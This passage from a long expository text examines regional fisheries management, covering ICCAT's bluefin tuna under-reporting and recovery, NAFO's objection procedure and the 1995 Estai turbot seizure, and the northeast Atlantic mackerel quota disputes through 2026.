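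False catch figures misled ICCAT's scientists as well as its inspectors. Reported catches fell sharply after 1996, but Porch and colleagues attribute the fall to under-reporting that began when ICCAT introduced a total allowable catch. By 2006 the scientists trusted the data so little that they stopped using their usual assessment method, which works backwards from the recorded catch of each generation of fish. In 2008 they formally concluded that the fleets had been catching nearly twice as much as members declared.

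ICCAT commissioned an independent review of its performance that year. The panel wrote that the management of eastern bluefin was "widely regarded as an international disgrace". It blamed members' failure to follow ICCAT's rules more than the rules themselves, and recommended suspending the fishery until members complied.

### The threat of a trade ban

In 2009 Monaco proposed listing Atlantic bluefin in Appendix I of CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, which would have ended international commercial trade in the fish. Japan was by far the largest market, so the ban would have ruined most of the Mediterranean fishery. An expert panel convened by FAO concluded that bluefin met the biological criteria for listing.

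ICCAT met in November 2009, four months before the CITES vote. Its members had already agreed to lower the TAC for 2010 to 19,950 tonnes. At the meeting they cut it further to 13,500 tonnes, which brought it in line with the scientific advice for the first time, and shortened the purse seine season to one month. CITES governments rejected the listing in March 2010.

Porch and colleagues have "little doubt" that the threat of a listing pushed ICCAT to act, and think ICCAT's action was a major reason the listing failed. The timing supports them, although the scientists' warnings, the critical review and pressure from campaigners all came to a head in the same year. The TAC was also already falling, so the threat probably explains the last third of the cut better than the whole change in policy.

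A trade ban differs from the retaliation in the game-theory models, where the other countries punish a cheat by fishing harder and so hurt themselves and the stock. CITES governments could have punished all of ICCAT's members at once, without knowing who had cheated. That made an inflated TAC risky for the members who agreed to it. It did much less to deter a single skipper from hiding fish, since the skipper would keep the whole gain and barely affect the chance of a ban.

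Dealing with that skipper required more detailed rules, which ICCAT had started to adopt before the CITES proposal. In 2007, after fleets exceeded the first year's limit, it required members to deduct the excess from later quotas. It also adopted a catch document that must accompany each fish to its final sale, a method another RFMO was already using for Patagonian toothfish. An earlier certificate had applied only to international trade, so it did not cover fish eaten in the country that caught them and could not show how much tuna went into cages.

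Members added more controls over the next few years:

- Every purse seiner carries an international observer, as do a fifth of longliners.
- Vessels over 24 metres have had to carry satellite trackers since 2010, and those over 15 metres since 2014.
- Crews may not use aircraft to look for tuna or transfer their catch to another ship at sea.
- Since 2014, ranches have had to film fish entering the cages with stereoscopic cameras, which measure their size to within 5 percent.

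Each member must also submit a yearly plan matching its fleet to its quota. According to Bjørndal's figures, the European Union cut its total capacity by 63 percent between 2008 and 2012, and its purse seine capacity by 79 percent. Japan went from 49 longliners to 20. Capacity here means the number of vessels times an assumed yearly catch per vessel (25 tonnes in Japan's plan), so the figures depend on that assumption. The fleets grew back as the TAC rose again, and by 2021 the EU had about three quarters of its 2008 capacity.

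Illegal fishing continues. In 2018 European police announced they had seized more than 80 tonnes of illegal bluefin in Operation Tarantelo, and ICCAT's scientists still refer to unreported catches that they cannot quantify. Flag states remain responsible for punishing offenders.

### Restraint or good luck?

The stock recovered faster than almost anyone had expected. One group of scientists predicted during the crisis that the adult population would fall by 75 percent between 2005 and 2011. In its 2014 assessment, ICCAT estimated that the spawning stock had grown from about 150,000 tonnes in the mid-2000s to about 500,000 in 2013.

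Bjørndal notes that the recovery plan seems to have had an almost immediate effect. Such speed is a reason for some doubt, since bluefin do not contribute fully to spawning until they are about five. Nearly all the adults of 2013 must have hatched by 2008, when the stock was at its lowest and the real cuts had hardly begun. The plan could have increased their number only by keeping boats from catching them, especially the two- and three-year-olds that the new size limit protected.

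A rough calculation suggests how much that mattered. Between 2008 and 2011 the fleets took at most about 74,000 tonnes, if they kept to the figures in the table and the 11,781 tonnes reported for 2011 is accurate. At the 2007 rate they would have taken about 244,000. The difference of 170,000 tonnes is about half the increase in the spawning stock. Some of the spared fish would have died anyway and others gained a lot of weight, so this gives only the scale of the effect.

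Fleets fishing the western stock have had strict limits since 1982, and scientists have never detected much illegal catch there. Yet the spawning stock kept falling until about 1992, showed no trend for the rest of the decade and grew only slowly after that. By 2013 it was still at about 55 percent of its 1970 level. Low catches evidently do not guarantee a rapid recovery if few young fish survive. The comparison with the eastern stock is imperfect because the two stocks mix, and overfishing in the east may have slowed the western stock's recovery.

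The eastern stock most likely recovered because it had some good spawning years in the 2000s and the cuts came in time to save the young fish. A fleet able to take 55,000 tonnes a year could otherwise have caught many of them. How much each factor contributed is uncertain because estimates of the number of young fish are "highly unstable", as ICCAT itself describes them. Two of the most influential measures of the recovery, catch rates in the Japanese longline fishery and in Moroccan and Spanish traps, also began to fall after the 2014 assessment.

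### Letting a formula set the limit

The argument about how much to catch resumed once the stock had grown. In 2017 ICCAT's scientists supported a total allowable catch (TAC) of up to 36,000 tonnes, but their report indicated that the TAC would have to be almost a quarter lower to give the stock even a 50 percent chance of growing further. Members raised the TAC to 36,000 tonnes by 2020. Whether that was quota inflation depends on the aim, since a stock already large enough to give its maximum sustainable catch does not have to keep growing.

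The science often leaves room for this kind of dispute. The 2014 assessment of the western stock used two assumptions about how many young fish a larger stock would produce. Under one, the spawning stock was about twice its target size, and under the other it was less than half the target. The scientists had no good evidence for preferring either assumption, so a delegate could ask for a higher or lower limit and cite the same assessment.

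ICCAT responded in 2022 by adopting a management procedure for each of the two bluefin stocks, which is a formula agreed in advance that turns stock data into a catch limit. Scientists first test candidate formulas in computer simulations, under many assumptions about how the stock behaves. Members then choose a formula that performs acceptably under all of those assumptions, so they no longer have to agree on which one is true. They also make this choice before they know what limit the formula will give.

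A simple procedure might change the catch limit in proportion to a survey index of the stock, by no more than 20 percent at a time. If the index rose from 100 to 112, a limit of 40,000 tonnes would become 44,800. If the index halved, the limit would fall only to 32,000, but it would fall again at the next review if the stock stayed low. ICCAT's own procedure is more elaborate and sets the catch limit for three years at a time.

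In November 2025 the procedure produced a TAC of 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028, up 19.3 percent from about 40,570. ICCAT (2025) reported that agreement came only after "long and intense discussions", which also covered new national shares. The procedure gives only the total, so the shares had to be negotiated.

A growing total makes that bargaining much easier. A country whose share fell by a tenth in 2025 would still have been able to catch 7 percent more fish. The European Union's share fell from 57 percent under the 2007 plan to 54 percent in 2020, while Norway, Turkey and Algeria gained. But the total rose from 13,500 tonnes in 2010 to 36,000 tonnes in 2020, so the EU could still catch far more than before. Members used to make room for new claims by ignoring the scientific advice, but since the recovery the larger stock has made room for them.

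So far the procedure has only raised the eastern limit. It has not yet required members to accept a large cut, which would be a much harder test. The new TAC is close to the 50,000 tonnes a year the fleets caught before the crisis, though the stock is now much larger. In one model that Bjørndal cites, the maximum sustainable catch is 35,800 tonnes, about a quarter below the new limit, but that figure depends heavily on how many young fish survive. The most profitable catch in the same model is only 20,100 tonnes, because tuna are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful and sell for more when landings are small.

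### Yellowfin and southern bluefin

ICCAT has done less well with some other tunas. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016) reports that a second independent review that year found ICCAT's management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, but raised a new concern about bigeye tuna. According to ICCAT, one of the three reviewers who gave this better verdict on bluefin had also served on the first panel.

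In 2011, ICCAT members limited the total Atlantic yellowfin catch to 110,000 tonnes a year but did not divide it into national shares, and catches have exceeded the limit in most years since. When the fleets together take 130,000 tonnes, no country has exceeded a quota of its own, so ICCAT cannot hold any one of them responsible for the excess. Governments then compete for the shared catch as individual skippers do in a race to fish.

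Southern bluefin, a separate species, has had national shares for decades, but they did not prevent cheating. In 2006 a review of Japanese market data indicated that Japan's longliners had been catching far more than their quota for many years. Japan disputed the size of the overcatch but accepted a cut in its yearly quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000.

The hidden catch also made the data less reliable. Scientists had relied on the catch rates of Japanese longliners to judge whether the stock was growing. In 2007, scientists at the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) reported that their confidence in those rates had "diminished considerably". They ran no new model of the stock that year. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* shows that they found no basis for revising their conclusions from the year before, and that the commission had already fixed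 the total allowable catch through 2009.

A formula based on false catch rates would have set the wrong limit, just as a committee would. The management procedure that CCSBT adopted in 2011 therefore combined the longline data with an aerial survey of young tuna. Its later procedure also uses genetic samples, which let scientists estimate the number of adults by counting the parent-offspring pairs among the fish they test. Fishing companies have much less scope to distort the survey or the genetic samples than their own logbooks.

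The total allowable catch rose from 9,449 tonnes in 2011 to 20,647 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026. Over roughly the same period, the estimated spawning stock grew from about 5 percent of its unfished size to 23 percent in the 2023 assessment.

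## Northwest Atlantic turbot: opting out of quotas

ICCAT's members dealt with an unwelcome limit by raising it for everybody. In the northwest Atlantic, a government that disliked its quota could instead declare that it did not apply to its own boats. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), an RFMO with 13 members, has regulated fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile zone since 1979. Most of the disputes concern the parts of the continental shelf beyond the 200-mile line: the "Nose" and "Tail" of the Grand Bank off Newfoundland and, farther east, the Flemish Cap.

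### How a member could opt out

NAFO's original treaty let members adopt limits by majority vote, but outvoted members could opt out through the objection procedure. Each member had 60 days after a vote to object. If one did, the others got extra time to object too. The limit then bound everyone except the objectors, but if most members objected, it bound nobody. A member could also stop observing a rule already in force by giving a year's notice.

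A country that objected to a quota kept its seat and vote, and could set its own quota. In the worked example, the sixth country could have sent out its 82 vessels without breaking any rule. Governments accept clauses like this because some states would otherwise refuse to join or would insist that every decision be unanimous. The procedure does at least make defection public. Anyone could look up the European Community's cod quotas in its official journal, while scientists had to guess how much bluefin the Mediterranean fleets were hiding.

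### Two governments and the northern cod

When Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986, they brought large distant-water fleets that had lost many of their fishing grounds as coastal states claimed 200-mile zones. The Community had few fish to offer them in its own waters. The Council of the European Communities set its own quotas for the NAFO area in *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2334/86* (1986) and repeated them for 1987 in *Council Regulation (EEC) No 500/87* (1987). The table compares these with the combined quotas for the Community, Spain and Portugal, which NAFO's *Quota Table for 1987* still listed separately.

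| Cod stock, 1987 | NAFO's quota (tonnes) | The Community's own quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | None | 68,560 |
| Southern Grand Bank | 12,345 | 26,400 |
| Flemish Cap | 6,465 | 7,500 |

If the other members had all caught their full quotas on the southern Grand Bank and the Community had caught the quota it set for itself, the total would have been about 47,000 tonnes, compared with NAFO's limit of 33,000.

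Northern cod was the largest of these stocks. NAFO's scientists told members in 1989 that, on average over the year, less than 5 percent of it was outside Canada's zone. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, Canada therefore managed the whole stock, and NAFO had banned fishing for it outside the zone since 1986. The Community replied that a ban outside the zone made no sense while Canadians fished the same stock inside it. Emery blames NAFO's weakness partly on the objection procedure, which "serves to legitimize the overfishing of established TACs".

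But Canada was catching far more of the cod. In 1988 its boats took 242,000 of the 269,000 tonnes caught, or 90 percent. The following January, Canadian government scientists concluded that they had overestimated the stock and that the limit would have to fall from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000 to meet Canada's own target for fishing pressure. The minister set it at 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses". That was almost twice the scientists' figure, about the same ratio as for ICCAT's bluefin limit in 2006. Canada's minister could not make the full cut even with only one country's fishermen to satisfy, rather than the dozens of governments that ICCAT's members had to satisfy.

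The spawning stock fell from about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes by 1992. That July, Canada closed its fishery, which had supported about 31,000 jobs.

Foreign fleets probably made the last years of the decline worse. Emery's figures for 1991 imply that foreign fleets took about 29 percent of the catch. Canada estimated from surveillance that the Community caught 41,900 tonnes, while Community members reported about 24,500. But Canadian catches alone in the late 1980s were well above the level that Canada's scientists recommended in 1989. The Community agreed not to fish northern cod in 1993, after Canada's closure had removed the Community's main argument for continuing.

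### The seizure of the *Estai*

With the cod gone, the two sides fought over turbot, also called Greenland halibut, a flatfish that lives in deeper water. Trawlers from Vigo in Spain had developed a fishery for it just outside Canada's zone. Their catch peaked at 50,000 tonnes, according to Andrés (2026) in the Vigo newspaper column *Derrota en NAFO again*.

NAFO set its first turbot limit, 27,000 tonnes, for 1995. Early that year, members voted narrowly to give Canada 60 percent (16,300 tonnes) and the European Union 12.6 percent (3,400 tonnes). The EU thought its share should reflect its recent catches, which were the largest. Canada thought that a fleet should not earn a claim by fishing hard just before the negotiation. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 69 percent, or 18,630 tonnes. If the EU had caught that amount and everyone else had caught their full quotas, the total would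 have been about 42,000 tonnes, more than 50 percent over the limit.

Canada had prepared for a confrontation. In 1990 a government review panel had recommended that Canada take over management of stocks that crossed its 200-mile limit, acting alone, but the minister at the time had declined. In May 1994 Parliament passed a law allowing officers to arrest foreign vessels on the high seas. The government first applied it to boats with no nationality or with flags of convenience, which few governments would defend. It also withdrew its consent for the International Court of Justice to hear disputes about these measures. In early March 1995 it extended the rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels.

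On March 9, Canadian patrol vessels chased the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 nautical miles from the coast. The crew cut the net loose and tried to escape. Officers fired warning shots with a machine gun, boarded the ship and took it to St. John's, where they arrested the captain. Canada later recovered the net, whose mesh was smaller than NAFO allowed, and displayed it in New York. The EU called the seizure illegal, and Spain sent armed patrol ships to protect its fleet. Later in March, Canadian officers cut the net of a second Spanish trawler.

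The two sides settled the dispute on April 20. Each got about 10,000 tonnes of turbot for 1995, and from 1996 the EU had the largest share of the quota outside the Canadian zone. Canada dropped the charges against the *Estai*, returned the money the owners had paid for the ship's release, and took Spain and Portugal off the list of countries whose boats it could arrest. Both sides agreed to propose stricter controls to NAFO.

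Spain had already taken Canada to the International Court of Justice. In December 1998 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 5 that it had no jurisdiction, because of the exception Canada had made in 1994. It did not decide whether the seizure was lawful.

### What the settlement bought

NAFO adopted the new controls as a trial beginning in 1996. Every vessel had to carry an observer, and about a third had to carry satellite trackers, which NAFO later required on all vessels. Members also agreed to inspect more vessels at sea and more landings in port.

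Turbot catches fell at once. NAFO's scientists estimated them at 15,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 1998, far below the level of the early 1990s. The new limit and shares took effect at the same time as the controls, so it is hard to tell how much the observers contributed to the drop.

The later record is worse. In 2002 Canada showed other members an analysis of observers' reports, which described boats exceeding their turbot quotas and fishing for species under moratorium. Only the flag state could punish these violations, and it often did little. Members adopted a rebuilding plan that limited the turbot catch to 20,000 tonnes in 2004, but the scientists estimated that fleets exceeded the plan's limits by more than a fifth in each of its first few years. Observers alone evidently did not keep catches within the quota, although the eastern Pacific tuna fishery provides better evidence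 of what they can do.

NAFO nevertheless relaxed the requirement. From the mid-2000s, a member could cut observer coverage to a quarter of its fishing if its vessels sent in daily catch reports electronically. This saved money, because an observer needs a berth and a wage for months at a time. It also meant relying more on skippers' own reports, which observers were meant to check. Some of the exemptions are now narrower. From 2026 it will be harder to get permission to sail without an observer, according to *Referat*, a meeting record from Norway's fisheries directorate (Fiskeridirektoratet).

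### Did force work?

Canadians often remember the turbot dispute as a case where force succeeded after years of meetings had failed. The speed of the settlement supports that view. The EU had objected to NAFO quotas for a decade, but six weeks after the seizure it accepted observers on every ship and a quota little more than half the size of the one it had set for itself.

But Canada also made concessions to get the agreement. It gave up about 6,300 tonnes of its 1995 quota, while the EU received almost three times what NAFO had offered. If Canada had conceded that much in February, the EU might not have objected. But the EU would then have had less reason to accept the observers, so the arrests probably did more to strengthen the controls than to change how the fish were divided. Governments were also finishing the UN Fish Stocks Agreement that summer, so some stricter inspection would probably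 have followed even without the arrests.

Several circumstances made the seizure possible. The trawlers worked within a day or two's sailing of Canadian ports and thousands of miles from their own. There were few of them, and each was valuable enough for its owner to want it back. The EU was divided because Britain, which had its own disputes with Spanish trawlers, refused to support sanctions. Canada and Spain were NATO allies, which made a wider conflict unlikely. The small-meshed net then helped Canada win over the public, although it had no bearing on the EU's right to object.

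Spanish patrol ships were on the fishing grounds, so another arrest could have led to an exchange of fire. Canada had also used force against a vessel whose government was exercising a right in a treaty that Canada had signed. Any coastal state with a navy could use the same justification, protecting fish beyond its zone, even if it cared much less about conservation. The method also depends on the balance of power. A small island state could hardly have arrested the trawlers of a country that bought its exports or paid for its harbours.

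### Making objectors explain themselves

In 2007 NAFO's members agreed to amend the treaty, and the amended version came into force in May 2017. Members now try to decide by consensus, and if that fails they need a two-thirds majority. A member can still object, but it must explain whether it considers the measure contrary to the treaty or unfairly discriminatory, and declare what it will do instead to conserve the stock. The objector, or the other members by a vote, can send the matter to an ad hoc panel, which reviews the explanation and the alternative measures and makes non-binding recommendations. A member can then take the dispute further under the treaty's settlement procedures.

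The South Pacific's RFMO has used similar panels. In 2013 Russia objected to receiving no quota for jack mackerel. A panel agreed that the decision discriminated against Russia but recommended a different remedy from the one Russia had chosen. In 2018 another panel rejected Ecuador's objection. A panel can therefore distinguish a fair grievance from a bid for more fish. NAFO had no formal way to do this in 1995.

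Objections at NAFO became much less common, but most of the decline came long before 2017. The EU largely stopped objecting to catch limits once the 1995 settlement had given it a share it could accept. The main objections after that concerned shrimp. Iceland rejected NAFO's limits on fishing days at the Flemish Cap, and Denmark, acting for the Faroe Islands and Greenland, objected for years to a very small quota on the Grand Bank. These were also disputes about shares. The new procedure may discourage weak objections, but an acceptable division of the catch seems to have done more to reduce objections overall.

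### The stocks in 2026

In 2024, 32 years after northern cod collapsed, NAFO reopened the fishery outside the Canadian zone. The EU and Canada jointly proposed the reopening, according to the European Commission's *NAFO Annual Meeting 2024* (2024), and NAFO revised the shares at the same time. Canada has about 95 percent, so the other members' share is close to the fraction of the stock that lives outside its zone. For some of them the quota is barely worth a voyage. Norway was entitled to 19 tonnes in 2025, Fiskeridirektoratet notes. The total limit rose from 18,947 tonnes that year to 40,000 in NAFO's table for 2026. In June 2026 Canada classed the stock as healthy and raised its own fleets' quotas by 55 percent, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026).

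NAFO closed the cod fishery on the Flemish Cap for ten years and reopened it in 2010. The limit for 2026 is 15,360 tonnes, up 21.8 percent, according to Fiskeridirektoratet's *Regulering av fisket etter torsk i NAFO-området i 2026* (2025).

NAFO's members met again in Vilnius from September 21 to 25, 2026. Andrés reports that they cut the quotas for turbot and cod even though the fishing grounds were in better condition, and argues that Canada has won every such meeting for 30 years in order to drive Spanish boats out. The Vigo fleet now catches less than 5,000 tonnes of turbot. However, the quota for Flemish Cap cod rose a year earlier, which is inconsistent with the column's account of cuts every year. NAFO also adopted a management procedure for turbot in 2010, so a lower turbot limit may reflect survey data more than Canadian pressure. Still, the complaint shows how people in Vigo see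 the settlement. Boat owners there gave Andrés's readers a similar account, saying they are staying on the grounds although the fishing pays less and less.

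## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: new claimants to a moving stock

Mackerel moved into the waters of countries that had hardly ever caught them, whereas Canada and Spain had fought over turbot on grounds that both already fished. Mackerel spawn in late winter and spring along the edge of the continental shelf, from Portugal to Scotland, and then swim north to feed. In the early 2000s the European Union, Norway and the Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark outside the EU, set a joint TAC and divided most of it among themselves. From about 2007 large numbers of mackerel began to spend the summer around Iceland, and a few years later some reached east Greenland. Warmer water, a growing stock and a search for food probably all contributed.

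The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises the region's governments on how much to catch. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. The northern waters between Norway and Greenland supplied about 10 percent of the total catch in 2006 and 41 percent in 2010.

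The old division had worked fairly well. The TAC was usually close to the scientific advice, but fleets often exceeded it. In 2005 they caught about 550,000 tonnes against a limit of 422,000.

### Three ways to claim a share

The law of the sea has no formula for dividing a shared stock, so each government argued for the principle that suited it.

Iceland argued that its share should reflect how much of the stock was in its waters, a principle negotiators call zonal attachment. Mackerel fattened there every summer on food that other Icelandic fish could have eaten. The share a country can claim this way depends on how the fish are counted, so the principle is less objective than it sounds. If 30 percent of a stock spends four months a year in a country's zone and none of it stays for the other eight, the country can claim 30 percent based on a summer survey, or 10 percent based on the average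 over the year. Countries near the spawning grounds can reply that the stock depends on those grounds to exist at all.

The EU and Norway based their claims on historical catches. Their fleets had fished mackerel for decades, while a country whose boats had caught almost none in 2005 had no record to cite. Using past catches this way protects existing jobs and boats.

The third argument was dependence. Fish are a large part of what Iceland and the Faroes export, while mackerel is a minor product for the EU as a whole. But the boats and processing plants of western Ireland and northeast Scotland also depend on mackerel, so the argument looks different when one compares ports instead of countries.

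### How separate quotas added up

The established parties had long refused Iceland a full seat at their talks because it had so little mackerel. Iceland set its own quota instead. The Faroes then decided their old share was too small and left the joint arrangement. For 2010 Iceland declared a quota of 130,000 tonnes and the Faroes one of 85,000, about six times what Faroese boats had caught the year before.

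Most of these countries set their quotas by multiplying the same scientific catch figure by the share they think they deserve. If the claimed shares add up to 140 percent, the quotas add up to 140 percent of that figure. The total can exceed the figure without any vote, whereas ICCAT's inflated quota in 2006 required one.

The table gives ICES's figures in thousands of tonnes. Where ICES advised a range, it shows the upper end.

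| Year | Advice | Sum of quotas | Catch | Quotas above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572 | 885 | 877 | 55% |
| 2011 | 672 | 959 | 950 | 43% |
| 2012 | 639 | 927 | 900 | 45% |
| 2013 | 542 | 906 | 937 | 67% |
| 2014 | 1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 38% |
| 2015 | 906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 36% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 37% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 37% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 81% |
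| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 12% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 18% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 41% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 49% |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 52% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 34% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 32% |

The low figure for 2019 is misleading because ICES first advised a catch of about 318,000 tonnes for that year, then more than doubled its advice in the spring after reworking its assessment. From 2010 to 2024 the fleets caught about 4.1 million tonnes more than ICES advised.

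The established fleets share the blame with the newcomers for catches above the advised amount. In 2011 and 2012, everyone except Iceland, the Faroes and Greenland caught almost exactly the whole of that amount, 668,000 tonnes and 635,000 tonnes. The other three took another 281,000 and 264,000 tonnes. The established fleets made no allowance for these catches, and the newcomers fished as if the others would cut back.

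### Sanctions, a partial deal and Brexit

In 2012 the EU gave itself the power to restrict trade with countries that allow unsustainable fishing of a shared stock. It used the power once in this dispute, against the Faroes in August 2013. The immediate cause was herring, another shared stock, but the EU banned imports of both herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control and closed its ports to the boats that fished them. Denmark, acting for the Faroes, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. The EU threatened Iceland with similar measures but never imposed them.

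In March 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroes agreed, without Iceland, on how to divide the mackerel catch for five years. The EU received 49.3 percent, Norway 22.5 and the Faroes 12.6, with the remaining 15.6 percent reserved for Iceland, Greenland and Russia. The EU lifted its sanctions on the Faroes that August. The sanctions may have made the Faroes keener to settle, but the settlement hardly punished them for their unilateral quotas, since they had caught only about 2 percent of the mackerel in 2006.

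The deal also failed to reduce the total, because the countries left out of it did not accept the share the others had set aside for them. In 2014 Iceland, Greenland and Russia together took 26 percent of the catch.

The three parties extended their arrangement to the end of 2020, when the United Kingdom left the EU's common fisheries policy. The UK became a separate coastal state, took over much of the EU's mackerel quota and could decide which foreign boats fished in its waters, where Norway and the Faroes had caught much of their mackerel. With no new agreement for 2021, Norway raised its quota from 22.5 to 35 percent of the advised total, and the Faroes raised theirs from 12.6 to 19.6 percent. Norway had criticized Iceland for a decade for doing much the same. Norway's catch rose by 39 percent between 2020 and 2022, and in 2021 the northern waters supplied 61 percent of the total catch.

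Buyers objected as well. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), whose blue label tells shoppers that fish comes from a sustainable fishery, suspended its mackerel certificates in 2012 because of the quota dispute, restored them after the 2014 deal, and suspended them all again in 2019. World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting* (2025) attributes the loss of certification to continued overfishing and the poor state of the stock. Like the threatened CITES ban on bluefin, losing the label hurts every fleet, regardless of which ones overfished. But it is a much weaker threat, since the fish can still be sold without the label. The quotas for 2021 to 2025 were still 32 to 52 percent above the scientific advice.

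### Why a newcomer gains by overfishing first

In the earlier Gordon-Schaefer example, six countries agree to run a total of 140 vessels, and each earns a profit of $8.2 million a year. If the fish then spread into a seventh country's waters and the six keep the same number of vessels, the seventh earns the most by sending out 70 of its own. It makes $12.25 million a year, and the profit of each of the original six falls to $4.1 million.

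Suppose the founders now offer the newcomer an equal seventh of the $49 million they could all make together. The newcomer refuses this $7 million because it will accept no less than $12.25 million, a quarter of the total. The founders would still gain by paying that much, because each would have $6.1 million left, compared with $4.1 million while the dispute lasts.

The founders could threaten to give up restraint altogether. If all seven countries chose their fleets separately, each would earn about $3.1 million, and the newcomer would lose three quarters of its profit. But the founders would lose another million dollars each, so the newcomer has some reason to doubt the threat.

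Overfishing also gives the newcomer evidence for a later claim to a share of the stock. With 70 of the 210 vessels, it takes a third of the catch, and if the parties eventually divide the stock by recent catches, each year of delay strengthens its case. For Alaskan halibut, the United States chose a cut-off date after which catches didn't count toward shares. No government had the authority to do this for mackerel, and countries would have disagreed about the date for the same reasons they disagreed about shares.

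Later events mostly fit the idea that unilateral fishing helps a country win a share. Iceland's boats took less than 0.1 percent of the mackerel in 2005, and in December 2025 three other governments accepted that its share should be 12.5 percent. Without the unilateral quotas, Iceland might have spent those years asking to be included in the talks. But a large catch was not enough by itself. Greenland took almost 6 percent in 2014 and Russia has caught about a tenth of the total since 2010, yet neither has an agreed share. Iceland also had mackerel in its waters, so any reasonable formula would probably have given it some share.

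### Where 299,010 tonnes came from

In September 2025 ICES advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70 percent less than it had advised for 2025. It estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the limit of 3.07 million tonnes under which scientists expect the stock to produce fewer young. In December the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes set a total allowable catch of 299,010 tonnes.

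They took the number from ICES's own list of alternatives. ICES measures fishing pressure as a rate, F. For mackerel the rate that gives the largest sustainable catch over time is 0.191, which means that fleets remove roughly a sixth of the fish they target in a year. When the spawning stock is below a trigger of 4.12 million tonnes, the usual rule lowers the rate in proportion:

F = 0.191 × (2.74 ÷ 4.12) = 0.127.

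At that rate the fleets would catch 299,010 tonnes. But once a stock has fallen below the critical limit, ICES applies a stricter rule, which allows only as much catch as would still leave an even chance of the stock being back above the limit after the next year. That gave 174,357 tonnes. The four governments applied the usual rule but not the stricter one.

ICES also published the risk that the stock would still be below the limit in 2027:

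| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Risk of being below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 174,357 (the advice) | 50% |
| 299,010 (the four parties' TAC) | 57% |
| 435,390 | 65% |
| 755,143 (same as 2025) | 79% |

The parties can fairly say that their choice added 7 percentage points to the risk while avoiding a much harsher cut for their fleets. The Scottish Government, in *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025), describes 299,010 tonnes as a catch scenario based on maximum sustainable yield. It calculates that the deal would hold total fishing by the coastal states to about 107.5 percent of the total allowable catch, instead of almost 118 percent. Norway's fisheries minister told WeAreAquaculture, in *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction in* (2025), that the agreement "keeps the door open" for the EU and Greenland.

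The EU fishing industry saw the agreement as a reward for bad behaviour. Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) argues that the other countries had inflated their quotas for years and then used them to justify larger shares. The four gave themselves 79.45 percent, which Europêche said left too little for the EU's claim. It asked the EU to use its position as the main export market for their seafood, "up to and including trade measures". The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* (2025) reports that the European Commission also complained that the four had not consulted it first.

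The catch figures support much of this complaint. Today's EU countries, which exclude the UK, took 37 percent of the mackerel catch in 2006 and 18 percent in 2024. The industry's appeal to its "sustainable track records" is weaker. The EU itself cut Spain's mackerel quotas from 2011 onward because Spanish boats had overfished in 2010.

### Adding up 2026

*Management of shared fish stocks* (Scottish Government, 2025) contains the agreed text, which gives the four parties' shares after quota transfers among them. The table converts these shares to tonnes. The figure for the EU and Greenland is the Scottish estimate of 107.5 percent minus the four parties' shares.

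| | Share of catch, 2006 | Share of catch, 2024 | Share of the 2026 TAC | Tonnes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 21% | 25% | 30.55% | 91,300 |
| Norway | 25% | 28% | 26.40% | 78,900 |
| Faroes | 2% | 8% | 12.00% | 35,900 |
| Iceland | 1% | 10% | 10.50% | 31,400 |
| EU and Greenland | 37% | 19% | About 28% | About 84,000 |
| Russia | 7% | 9% | 22.6% | 67,548 |
| Total | | | About 130% | About 389,000 |

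The four parties' quotas come to about 237,600 tonnes, which by itself exceeds the scientific advice for the total catch by 36 percent. They left 61,400 tonnes of their own TAC for the EU, Greenland and Russia, but Russia's quota alone was larger than that. Each of the four may also carry over up to 10 percent of its quota from 2025, or borrow up to the same amount from 2027. Norway's Institute of Marine Research expects a total catch of about 400,000 tonnes, 2.3 times the advice.

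In December, EU ministers tried to set an example by adopting the 70 percent cut that ICES had recommended. On March 30, 2026, they replaced it with a cut of 48 percent, the same as the four parties, as Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026) reports. Talks to persuade the neighbours had failed, according to The Peninsula's *EU ups mackerel quotas to match UK despite overfishing concerns* (2026). If the EU and Greenland had applied their 28 percent share to the lower total that ICES advised, they would have caught about 35,000 tonnes less, roughly 9 percent of the expected total catch. Only their fleets would have reduced their catch further, but the other countries would have shared the benefit.

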